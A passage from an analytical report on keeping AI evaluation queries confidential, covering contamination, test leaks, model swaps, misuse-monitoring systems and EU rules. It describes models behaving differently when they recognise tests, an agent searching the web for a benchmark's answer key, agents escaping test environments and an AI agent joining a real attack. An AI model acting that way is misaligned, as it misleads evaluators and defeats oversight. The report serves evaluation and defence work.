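The second term shrinks as training grows, so *E* is the lowest loss that a model could reach with unlimited computation. For models trained without any copies of the test, *E* was 3.594. Almost every model trained on even one copy reached a lower loss than that, yet models trained on up to 10 copies solved hardly any more problems than models trained on none. Showing that a model has seen a test therefore doesn't show that its score is much too high.

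Long answers are harder to recite than short ones. If a model has a 99% chance of recalling each token, it has about a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution, but only a 2% chance with 400 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly. Raising it from 0 to 1 in their largest model, which had trained on 316 copies, reduced accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and almost 100% on solutions of around 400 tokens. Length offers less protection for tests such as FrontierMath, where the answer is often a single integer.

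More training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copied test items, as did fine-tuning heavily contaminated models on MATH's training portion. Commercial model developers usually do a lot of further training, but they could also train on a leaked test at the end, when little further training would dilute its effect.

These figures are hard to apply to a frontier model. A model with 2 trillion parameters is almost 6,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, and may need far fewer copies. It can also solve many of the problems itself, so a partial memory might be enough. But an evaluator's queries normally lack the solutions that Schaeffer and colleagues included. Balloccu and colleagues argue that questions with instructions can help a model even without answers, citing a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on such text improved performance.

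The experiment gives some support for relying on zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. A stray log that enters the training data once may have little effect on a score, whereas repeated training on a test takes more deliberate effort, which penalties can deter. Those who want technical protection can reply that nobody has published an equivalent experiment on a frontier model.

Evaluators can also ask questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI has a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems with no known solution as of August 2026, so models had no solutions to memorise at the start. When someone solves a problem, Epoch AI can exclude it for models whose training data ends after that date.

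### Training on similar questions

Singh and colleagues' experiment suggests that a developer may not need the exact test items. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, replacing part of the usual training data with samples from Chatbot Arena. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the same website. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

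| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 112%. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the Arena data did not make the model better at everything. Singh and colleagues made little effort to optimise the training, so a developer that tried harder might gain more.

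Some of the gain may have come from repeated prompts, since Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. The model probably also learned what kinds of questions Arena users ask and what style of answer does well.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a static test graded by a model, so the result doesn't show that a developer could get a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself, where people ask new questions and choose the winners. The objection is fair, though the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does specify ArenaHard. The experiment may be more relevant to confidential tests than to Chatbot Arena, because many confidential tests are also static and graded by a model.

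Keeping test items secret does little to stop developers from training models on similar ones if the format is public. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became known, and could have trained it on similar puzzles without access to the private tasks. This might help explain why Opus 5 improved much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games. The ARC Prize team attributes the ARC-AGI-3 improvement to better reasoning.

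*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* proposes releasing all of the site's data so that every developer can practise on it. This could make a ranking fairer, because the companies with the most traffic would lose their advantage. But it would be a bad way to run a safety test, which is meant to determine whether each model is safe enough to release. If every developer practised on the test, all the models could look safer than they were.

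### Safety tests err the other way

Leaked test items usually make a model look more capable than it is. In a test of how often a model gives unsafe answers, a leak can make the model look less dangerous than it is.

Suppose a model answers 10% of one type of request unsafely. The developer sees the test prompts and trains the model to refuse some of them. If this removes 60% of the failures on the test but doesn't change how the model answers other requests, the failure rate on the test falls from 10% to 4%. A regulator with a limit of 5% would approve the model. Among a million similar requests from users, it would give about 100,000 unsafe answers instead of the 40,000 that the test suggested.

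A leak removes a share *f* × *r* of the unsafe answers in a safety test, just as it removes that share of the wrong answers in a capability test. An error of six percentage points would be modest in a mathematics score, but here it hides more than half of the unsafe answers.

Exposure can inflate scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, as it can on other capability tests. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology test may look more dangerous than it is, which could delay its launch unnecessarily. A developer that wanted to avoid a delay could train the model to fail the exposed questions.

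Fixing the failures that a test reveals is also a normal way to make a model safer. If training teaches the model to recognise a whole class of dangerous requests, the rate for users may really fall to 4%. An evaluator can check this by testing the model on new prompts of the same kind. With 200 old and 200 new prompts, a difference between 4% and 10% would be about 2.4 times its standard error. With 50 of each, it would be only about 1.2 times, and the evaluator could easily mistake it for chance.

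### Errors that secrecy doesn't prevent

Mistakes in a test can distort results as much as a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in widely used scoring software that gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, and they worked with the software's developers to fix it. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

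A developer can also get a misleadingly high score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. On a 200-question test, a model with a true score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 27 equally good versions of that model took the test and their chance errors were independent, the highest score would average about 57%.

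LMArena says the effect on its own site is much smaller, about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Under the usual rating formula, that is the difference between winning 50% and 51.6% of comparisons. LMArena also says the effect disappears as new votes come in, but a fixed private test has no such correction.

Enclaves and encryption wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer needs only the scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those for private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once.

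### When the developer recognises the test

A developer can also distort a test without keeping any of the questions, by serving the evaluator a different model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a model that does well in a safety evaluation may be less useful to customers. The developer therefore has a motive to give the evaluator a more cautious version than it gives customers.

Volkswagen programmed cars to emit less during emissions tests, and researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. An evaluator can check a language model in a similar way by sending the same prompts through its own account and through an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't associate with it. If the model gave unsafe answers to 4% of 400 prompts on the evaluator's account and 10% on the other, the difference would be about 3.4 times its standard error. The evaluator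 would need to use prompts it didn't mind exposing.

Nobody appears to have caught an AI developer doing what Volkswagen did. A milder case involved Llama 4. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, Meta may have used a version "optimized for conversationality" on Chatbot Arena that differed from the one available to users. Singh and colleagues say the site did not guarantee that the two versions would match. Meta would not have needed to recognise a test in progress, because it chose which version to enter.

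An evaluator can test for a swapped model by asking harmless questions and comparing how often each answer appears. Suppose the evaluator asks for the name of a random animal 500 times on each of two accounts. If "otter" makes up 30% of the answers on one account and 22% on the other, the difference is almost three times its standard error. Asking hundreds of such questions would make the test more sensitive, though the evaluator would have to allow for the larger number of comparisons.

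A difference would not prove cheating, because the developer might be trying out an update on some customers or using a compressed copy of the model on busy servers. A developer could also defeat the check by swapping models only for questions that looked like part of a safety test.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. This would help evaluators notice when an honest developer changes the model. To prevent deliberate swaps, someone would also have to verify that the developer hadn't given two different models the same identifier, perhaps by using an enclave to compute a hash of the weights.

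### When the model recognises the test

The model has to process the queries even if the developer can't read them, so it may recognise a test from the style of the questions. It may also have learned during training to behave differently in tests.

*Glasseek* (2026) describes an AI agent that used web search to look for benchmark material. In one case, the agent suspected that a page it found was about a benchmark for AI agents. It opened a research paper, requested the text of the benchmark question and any answer, and found that the correct answer was "Copper". In another case, it guessed that a question came from a benchmark called DeepHalluBench and looked for the original data file.

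Evaluators can stop a model from looking up answers by turning off its web access, but it may still recognise the test. Secure enclaves and homomorphic encryption don't help with this either, because the model still processes the same question using everything it learned in training.

A model that recognises tests can produce the same results as a leak. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of dangerous requests from ordinary users but to only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three quarters of the test prompts, the observed rate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. This matches the earlier example, although the developer has never seen any of the prompts.

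Testing with new prompts would reveal a leak, but it might not reveal that the model recognises when it is being tested, because the model could recognise the new prompts as tests too. The evaluator would need prompts that looked like ordinary use. These are easier to write for a test of medical advice, which people often request, than for a test about nerve agents.

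## Whether misuse can be detected without reading the tests

Whether a developer needs to read an evaluator's traffic depends on which problem the developer is looking for. Someone might steal the evaluator's access key, a model working as an agent might leave its test environment, or the evaluator might have a dishonest employee. Some evidence of these problems isn't in the text of the queries.

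An access key is a string of characters that identifies an account to the developer's servers. A thief who copies it can use the model as if they were the evaluator. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a stolen key is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary on its own. But the evaluator knows how many requests it sent. If it recorded 2,000 and the developer counted 2,340, someone else may have sent the other 340. The two sides can compare these counts every hour without revealing any test questions.

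The best evidence that an agent has left its test environment is in its commands and network connections, which the evaluator can usually see. In the July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), security monitoring took three days to reveal what the agents were doing. Software that read their commands might have caught them sooner.

Misuse by an evaluator's own employee is the hardest kind to detect without reading the tests, but it may also be the kind that reading them helps least to detect. Suppose a biologist at a government institute slips 20 questions for a private project into a test with 2,000 queries about pathogens. A reviewer at the developer could read every query and notice nothing, because the whole test consists of similar questions. The institute could compare the queries with a list that a second person had approved, but there is no such list when testers improvise,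 as they do when trying to break a model's safeguards.

### Two systems for business customers

In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Both systems look for misuse across many requests without the company's staff reading them.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation might be innocent, but together they could be preparation for an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic has documented a real operation against roughly 50 organisations,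 in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

For a bank that uses either system, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The bank sends a prompt, and the model reads it and answers as usual.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the bank controls.
3. Automated software reads the stored text from many requests together and looks for signs of misuse.
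4. If it finds something, it sends the bank an alert.
5. The bank's security staff look up the conversations in their own records and investigate.

The systems differ in some of the details:

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the text stored? | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing encrypted storage on its own servers | In the customer's cloud account |
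| Who holds the encryption keys? | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| Who runs the software that reads the text? | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service |
| What does the developer learn from an alert? | Its category and severity | Anthropic hasn't specified |
| Who investigates? | The customer, who may share text with OpenAI | The customer |
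| How far had it got by early December 2026? | Tests with early customers | Public beta for eligible customers |

OpenAI planned to start a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Neither seems to have appeared by early December, though OpenAI could have added customers without announcing it. OpenAI's preview doesn't explain how the software gets permission to decrypt the text, which categories it uses or how far back it looks.

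Anthropic has got further. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The monitoring software produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. Customers can download it or send it to their security team's existing software. Pogorelec adds that the monitoring can also catch agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

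Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. An evaluator that wants to keep Anthropic's staff from reading its questions should therefore check that it has turned on automated review as well as the other two.

It should also ask whether Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged content applies to the version of zero data retention (ZDR) that comes with EFS, because the sources appear to contradict each other. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies once the text has reached the customer's storage. But Anthropic's documentation lists the exception under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", and that section doesn't distinguish this version of ZDR from the older one.

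Both systems still process each prompt in readable form while the model answers it, so neither provides the input privacy described at the start. They also need a record of past requests because, as Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia pointed out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Gogia thought Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate cases itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case material and the vendor to hold only the alert. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that its customers could hold the case material too.

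### Whether these systems suit evaluators

An evaluator may not be able to get EFS. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks organisations to apply and says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

The alerts are a bigger difficulty because EFS looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, which an evaluator's dangerous-capability tests imitate. Suppose EFS flags 90% of such requests. The institute's 2,000 test queries would produce about 1,800 alerts, with a standard deviation of about 13 if each query is flagged independently. The biologist's 20 private questions would add about 18 more, too few for anyone to tell from the number of alerts that something was wrong.

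The total number of requests would be more revealing, because the institute planned 2,000 and the developer counted 2,020. A careful biologist would hide the 20 extra requests by removing 20 test questions, but then the institute would be missing 20 results.

These systems also assume that the customer has someone who can investigate alerts. According to Help Net Security, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank has a security team that can investigate a trader or a programmer, but at a nonprofit with ten employees, the person who reads the alerts may also be the person who wrote the test, and possibly the one misusing the model.

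OpenAI can use an alert to decide whether to act against an account, and a customer who wants to appeal can share the relevant text. If OpenAI suspended an evaluator halfway through a test, the evaluator might have to choose between showing its questions and losing the results. The evaluator could avoid this by agreeing with OpenAI beforehand that biology alerts from its account would not lead to automatic suspension. But if OpenAI ignored those alerts altogether, it would also ignore any caused by someone who had stolen the account's key.

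For a cyber test, the software would also need a way to distinguish the targets the agent may attack from those it may not, because the commands for breaking into a practice server and a hospital's server can be identical except for the address. An evaluator could give the monitor a list of permitted addresses, which reveals very little about the test. A monitor that relied only on the test's instructions could wrongly treat real systems as a simulation, as the Anthropic models did.

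EFS has one advantage for evaluators, which is that it blocks some ways of exposing a test by accident. According to Anthropic's documentation, the batch service refuses new jobs under EFS instead of storing them. Customers who use their own encryption key also can't use structured outputs with the most capable models, so an evaluator running a multiple-choice test can't force the model to reply with a single letter and has to extract its choice from ordinary text.

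An evaluator can use different retention settings for different tests. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an organisation can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace (a separate area within its account) and leave the others as they are. An evaluator with access to EFS could run public jailbreak prompts in a workspace with retention, where Anthropic's staff can help investigate, and keep its private questions in another.

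### What the alerts reveal

An alert contains much less information than a question, but evaluators may still want to limit it. Information theory gives an upper bound. If a system attaches one of several labels to each request, and label *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the average information per label, in bits, is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Suppose there are eight possible labels, including "nothing found". The formula gives its highest value, log₂ 8 = 3 bits, when all eight are equally likely. A bank's requests would give a value close to zero, averaging about 0.11 bits per label if 99% of them produce "nothing found" and the other seven labels share the remaining 1% equally. A varied safety test could come much closer to 3 bits, so the same system reveals more about an evaluator than about a bank.

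A developer can't work out a question from three bits. Thousands of different questions would get the label "biology", and a developer couldn't learn much about the test by training a model on biology in general. But a series of labels can reveal the test plan. If an account produces 40 biology alerts and 25 cyber alerts on Monday, and the same sequence again on Tuesday, the developer can guess the topics and the approximate number of questions, and that the evaluator is repeating the test. If the software also scores the model's answers, the severity of an alert might show which topics the model gave dangerous help with. The developer could then make the model more cautious about those topics before the final round.

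Evaluators can make the series of labels less informative by shuffling their questions, and developers can do so by accepting totals instead of individual alerts. With eight possible labels, separate labels for 200 requests carry up to 600 bits. The totals for each label carry at most about 41 bits, because there are about 2.9 trillion possible sets of totals. Reporting totals daily would delay a warning by up to a day, which might be acceptable for a pattern of odd questions but not for a stolen key. The system could report a suspected theft immediately without mentioning any topic.

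Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under ordinary ZDR, so an evaluator with that arrangement may already be generating such a series of labels.

### Other ways to monitor a test

The alternatives work better against some threats than others, and several exist only in part:

| Design | Dishonest employee | Stolen key | Agent that leaves its environment | Has anyone built it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
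| Classifiers inside a secure enclave | Little help, because the test itself sets off alerts | Helps if they know the evaluator's usual activity | Helps if they have a list of permitted targets | OpenAI is exploring it |
| Logs that open only with joint consent | Helps an investigation | Helps an investigation | Helps an investigation | The cryptography exists, but neither business system offers it |
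| Independent monitor | Can compare queries with the approved test | Can spot unusual activity | Can stop the test if it sees the commands | AWS monitors business customers |
| Vetted accounts with agreed limits | Fewer people have access | A copied key may not work elsewhere | Sets the permitted targets in advance | In part; AISI has special access |
| Spending or rate limits | Limits extra questions | Limits what the thief can do | May stop a long attack | Yes, on commercial APIs |

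A developer could put its safety classifiers in the same secure enclave as the model and the test. The evaluator could check through attestation which software was running, and the enclave would send out only the labels. The developer might want to hide how its classifiers work so that the evaluator couldn't learn to evade them, but hidden code could leak the test's text by encoding it in the labels. Three-bit labels on 2,000 requests could carry 6,000 bits, enough for about 750 characters at eight bits each, or perhaps two or three questions. If the enclave instead released only a single set of daily totals for those requests, the code could leak no more than about 64 bits, or eight characters.

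An enclave can limit what even a dishonest monitor reveals, which an ordinary server can't do, but it is harder to operate. The classifiers need records of earlier requests, and if those are stored outside the enclave, whoever runs the machine might supply an old copy. Every improvement to a classifier also changes its hash, so the evaluator would have to approve the new version, perhaps in the middle of a test. *Improving Safety with Privacy* (Tetali), the summary of a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges. It presents this kind of monitoring as an open area of exploration. OpenAI's preview of Private Safety Processing doesn't mention enclaves.

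Jointly opened logs would keep a complete record that no single organisation could read. Adi Shamir published a suitable method in 1979. In a toy version, the key to the log is 7, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 11. Someone draws a line that starts at the key and rises by a random amount, such as 4, at each step:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x*

Each party gets the remainder after dividing a value of *f* by 11. The evaluator gets 0 from *f*(1), the developer gets 4 from *f*(2), and an independent arbitrator gets 8 from *f*(3). Any two of them can work out the line and recover the key, *f*(0). For example, the evaluator and the developer see that the line rises by 4 between their points, so the key is 0 − 4, which leaves a remainder of 7. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line that passes through their point.

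With this arrangement, an evaluator whose key was stolen could open the log with the developer the same day. A developer that suspected the evaluator itself would have to convince the arbitrator. If each day's log had its own key, opening Tuesday's log would not expose Wednesday's questions.

If the developer's server wrote the log, it could encrypt each query on arrival, but it would see the text first, and the evaluator would have to trust the developer not to keep another copy. If the evaluator wrote the log, a dishonest employee could leave queries out. An enclave could write it instead. A log that nobody reads can't alert anyone to misuse, so this design only works alongside something that can.

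Cloud companies already act as a kind of independent monitor. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and that its own staff may review what its classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It doesn't share the retained text with the models' developers. This seems to conflict with the AWS terms described earlier, which required Fable 5 customers to agree to share data with Anthropic. The page is from AWS's European cloud documentation, and details may vary by region, so an evaluator should get a written answer from AWS before sending anything.

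On the same page, AWS promises zero data retention until 31 December 2026 to customers who are eligible for EFS. After that, it will keep their traffic for up to 30 days, though customers are due to get the option of using their own storage and keys. An evaluator planning a test for January 2027 may need to set up that storage and those keys first.

A monitor chosen for the purpose could do more than a cloud company. It could receive the approved questions in advance, check each query against them and look into any that didn't match. That would probably be the best way to catch the biologist. The evaluator would have to show its whole test to one more organisation, although if the queries had to match exactly, the monitor could compare hashes instead of the questions themselves.

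Vetting an account begins with identifying its users. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. There are so few trusted testers that a developer can get to know each one. The developer and evaluator might agree that three named people will send at most 2,050 requests to one model between 1 and 14 March, and that the model's agents may attack only twelve listed machines. Software can enforce these limits without reading the tests. If each person also had to log in with a physical security device, a thief who copied the access key couldn't use it elsewhere.

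With a limit of 2,050, a thief who got in after the test would have only 50 requests left. In the earlier best-of-N example, 50 attempts at a jailbreak would succeed about 39% of the time, which is still high, compared with about 95% for 300 attempts. A limit does even less for a model without safeguards, which may answer the thief's first question. It also might not stop an agent from doing harm, because one command can be enough. A tight limit can also interrupt an honest test if some requests time out and the evaluator has to resend them.

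### Trusting the software

The main objection to the two business systems is that the developer's software still reads the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that a company's systems may still be able to see what its staff can't. Neither company has published its criteria for a cyberattack or for unsafe use. A developer could add a rule to recognise benchmark questions, and an evaluator might never find out. The customer's own keys don't solve this, because the software needs permission to use them. A log of each use would show that the software had opened a file, but not what it did with the contents.

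Much depends on who runs the software. The same article quotes Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, describing "automated systems we provide to you". But Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, said in Help Net Security's report that "Anthropic operates the detection". A customer running the software could cut off every network connection except the one for alerts, but if Anthropic runs it, the customer has to trust Anthropic to cut off those connections.

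One argument for letting developers read the traffic is that automated systems miss some misuse. Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer helps by confirming real misuse and clearing up false alarms, and EFS leaves that job to the customer. This is probably an improvement for most external tests, because the evaluator's reviewer knows what the test contains and can recognise a question that doesn't belong, where the developer's reviewer would have to guess. However, the developer's reviewer may know more about new attack methods, and is more independent if the evaluator's own staff are under suspicion.

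A related worry is that nobody will see the whole of a large attack. An attacker could ask about a weakness through one company's account and about remote access through another's, and each company would investigate its own alerts, if there were any. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their systems are meant to catch misuse across accounts, but neither has explained whether those systems can compare accounts belonging to different customers. This matters a great deal for the developer's overall safety, but less for an external test, where one evaluator normally holds all the accounts.

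Attackers may also avoid detection by spreading their requests out over time. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hasn't said how long a period the software examines, so customers can't work out what an attacker could hide this way. Evaluators have some protection because their tests are short. If a key expires after two weeks, a thief has at most two weeks over which to spread requests.

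Both sides could learn more by measuring how well the software works. The developer, or a third party both sides trust, could stage 50 thefts and attacks from accounts set up for the purpose, without using any of the evaluator's questions. If the software caught 45 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. Real attackers would probably be caught less often, because they would try to avoid whatever the software was known to catch. The case of the dishonest biologist would be harder to stage, because someone would have to write a realistic test about pathogens in which to hide the false questions.

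## What laws, codes and access agreements require

Most external tests happen only because the developer agrees to them, so the developer can usually also decide what happens to the test queries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the safety frameworks of three large developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible".

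### Bargaining power

An evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has good reason not to press for better terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who controlled the resources behind twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. The paper also cites an argument that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Demands about confidentiality could presumably put that access at risk too.

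An organization that runs a publicly recognized benchmark has some bargaining power because developers want its scores and it can withhold them, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with Fable 5. Safety evaluators have less. If a biosecurity group refuses to test a model because the developer insists on keeping the questions, the developer loses a result that might have been reassuring but also avoids one that might have been embarrassing.

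The developer can also look for a less demanding evaluator. Suppose five organisations could run a test, and each independently has a 40% chance of accepting terms that let the developer keep the questions. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Evaluators would have much more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum terms.

Public bodies can sometimes set the terms themselves. The US standards agency NIST runs a testing programme called AITE, to which developers submit their models. According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, developers must accept a participation agreement, and NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret. In a separate challenge on generative AI, NIST forbids participants to examine the test data by hand or train on it until the challenge ends. Participants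 accept these rules because they want an official result, so a frontier developer that doesn't want one can choose not to take part.

### The EU's code of practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, has a more explicit rule. In Appendix 3.5, signatories promise not to harm the integrity of external evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators expressly permit it.

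The word "analysing" arguably makes this rule stricter than zero data retention (ZDR), under which safety classifiers still score queries. Read literally, the rule requires the evaluator's permission for that scoring too. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which the rule covers only analysis that harms the integrity of the test, and a developer could argue that an automated misuse check does no such harm.

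The rule helps evaluators by default because a developer must ask permission to keep their questions. But it doesn't stop the developer from making that permission a condition of access, and an evaluator with little bargaining power may agree.

The storage rule has no exception besides the evaluator's permission, but signatories can sometimes do without an external evaluation altogether:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was on the market before the chapter's publication or has been through the full risk assessment. Its scores on relevant benchmarks can't be higher, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk.
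- The developer fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The second exception could weaken the evaluators' position further. If every qualified evaluator rejected a developer's terms, the developer might argue that it had searched for an evaluator and found none. The appendix does not address whether a search counts if the developer offered unreasonable terms.

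The code also covers only tests of systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation or loss of control over a model. It would not normally cover a puzzle benchmark. Evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security to qualify, but the details are still unsettled. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in June 2026, the Commission's AI Office asked experts how independent and qualified these evaluators should be.

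A different rule, Measure 3.5, applies when outsiders test a model as part of monitoring after its release:

| | External tests in the full risk assessment (Appendix 3.5) | External tests after release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| May the developer store or analyse test data? | Only with the evaluator's express permission | It may store and analyse "evaluation results" to assess and reduce systemic risk |
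| May it train on the data? | No separate rule, but it would need permission to store or analyse the data | Only with the evaluator's express permission |
| May it retaliate against the evaluator? | No specific rule | No, if the evaluator meets certain conditions |

It is unclear whether "evaluation results" include the questions. If they do, a developer could keep the 200 questions from a biology test as long as it used them to make the model safer. The developer couldn't train on them without permission, but its staff might write similar training prompts.

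The code binds only its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The AI Act applies to all of these companies and requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate those models, but it has no equivalent rule about evaluators' queries. Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the act. If a signatory kept an evaluator's queries, the evaluator could complain to the Commission, but it is not a party to the code and would probably need its own contract to claim compensation.

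Other parts of the code give developers reasons to keep information about tests. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, though the description need not include the questions. They must also report serious incidents involving their models, including, as far as they know, the inputs that contributed to the incident. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. If an agent in an external cyber test broke into a hospital's network, the developer would need some of the test queries for its report, and would have to ask the evaluator for them if it had no copy.

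### When the Commission runs the test

*Article 92* of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models without the developer's consent, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the evaluations are meant to assess whether a company is complying with the act and to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

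The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to make a developer "disable any logging measures that could track or record the Commission's access" where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require this. Unlike the code, the regulation applies whether or not the developer has signed anything.

The power is discretionary, so it protects queries only if the Commission uses it. Turning off the logs doesn't hide the queries during processing. But the same regulation lets the Commission request the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and any access the developer's own employees have. With the weights, the Commission could run the test on its own computers. With access to the developer's machines, it could check that the logs were off.

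Test questions could still reach the developer's outside advisers if the Commission tried to fine the company, because the company has a right to see the evidence. The Commission would give access to the full file to a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who could use it only for the case and could not share it with the company. If one of them took a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, they would have to tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer had access to the file.

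The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances, and the right of access doesn't cover its internal documents. But it can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. If its case depended on a model's dangerous answers to 12 secret questions, it might have to reveal those questions.

These protections cover only the Commission's own tests and those of its appointed experts. When choosing an expert, the Commission considers any contracts the expert has had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable safeguard against bias, but it may count against the evaluators with the most experience testing frontier models, since many of them work under contract with developers.

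### What voluntary standards leave out

Voluntary guidance has done little to address the neglect of evaluators' privacy, which Bucknall and colleagues criticised in 2025. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, described its members' approaches to third-party assessments. OpenAI described its own practice in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and advised evaluators in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. The biosecurity group SecureBio helped write the standard and has added practices of its own.

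| Text | Rule on developers storing or reading test queries | Rule on developers training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | None | None |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | OpenAI has provided ZDR "where needed" | None |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | None | None, though it warns about contamination |
| SecureBio's practices | None | Developers may not train on any part of its evaluations |

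The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to follow strict data-handling protocols, keep to confidentiality agreements and control access to what they learn. It lists no matching duties for developers. Yet it notes that outside testers may be especially useful in classified areas, where the developer may lack the necessary data. Test questions are likely to be most sensitive in those areas.

OpenAI's 2026 playbook recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, but doesn't discuss how to keep a private task private once it reaches OpenAI's servers. The 2025 post is more helpful on this point, but its phrase "where needed" presumably means that OpenAI makes the final decision.

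The post also includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. They define OpenAI's confidential information to include the evaluator's work product, and they require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Information that an evaluator already had is exempt, so the evaluator can keep using an existing test freely, but this exemption does not oblige OpenAI to keep the test secret. One excerpt refers more generally to a "Disclosing Party" and a "Receiving Party", so that agreement may also protect the evaluator's secrets. If it does, the protection lasts two years, or longer for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and the full contracts may well contain terms on test queries.

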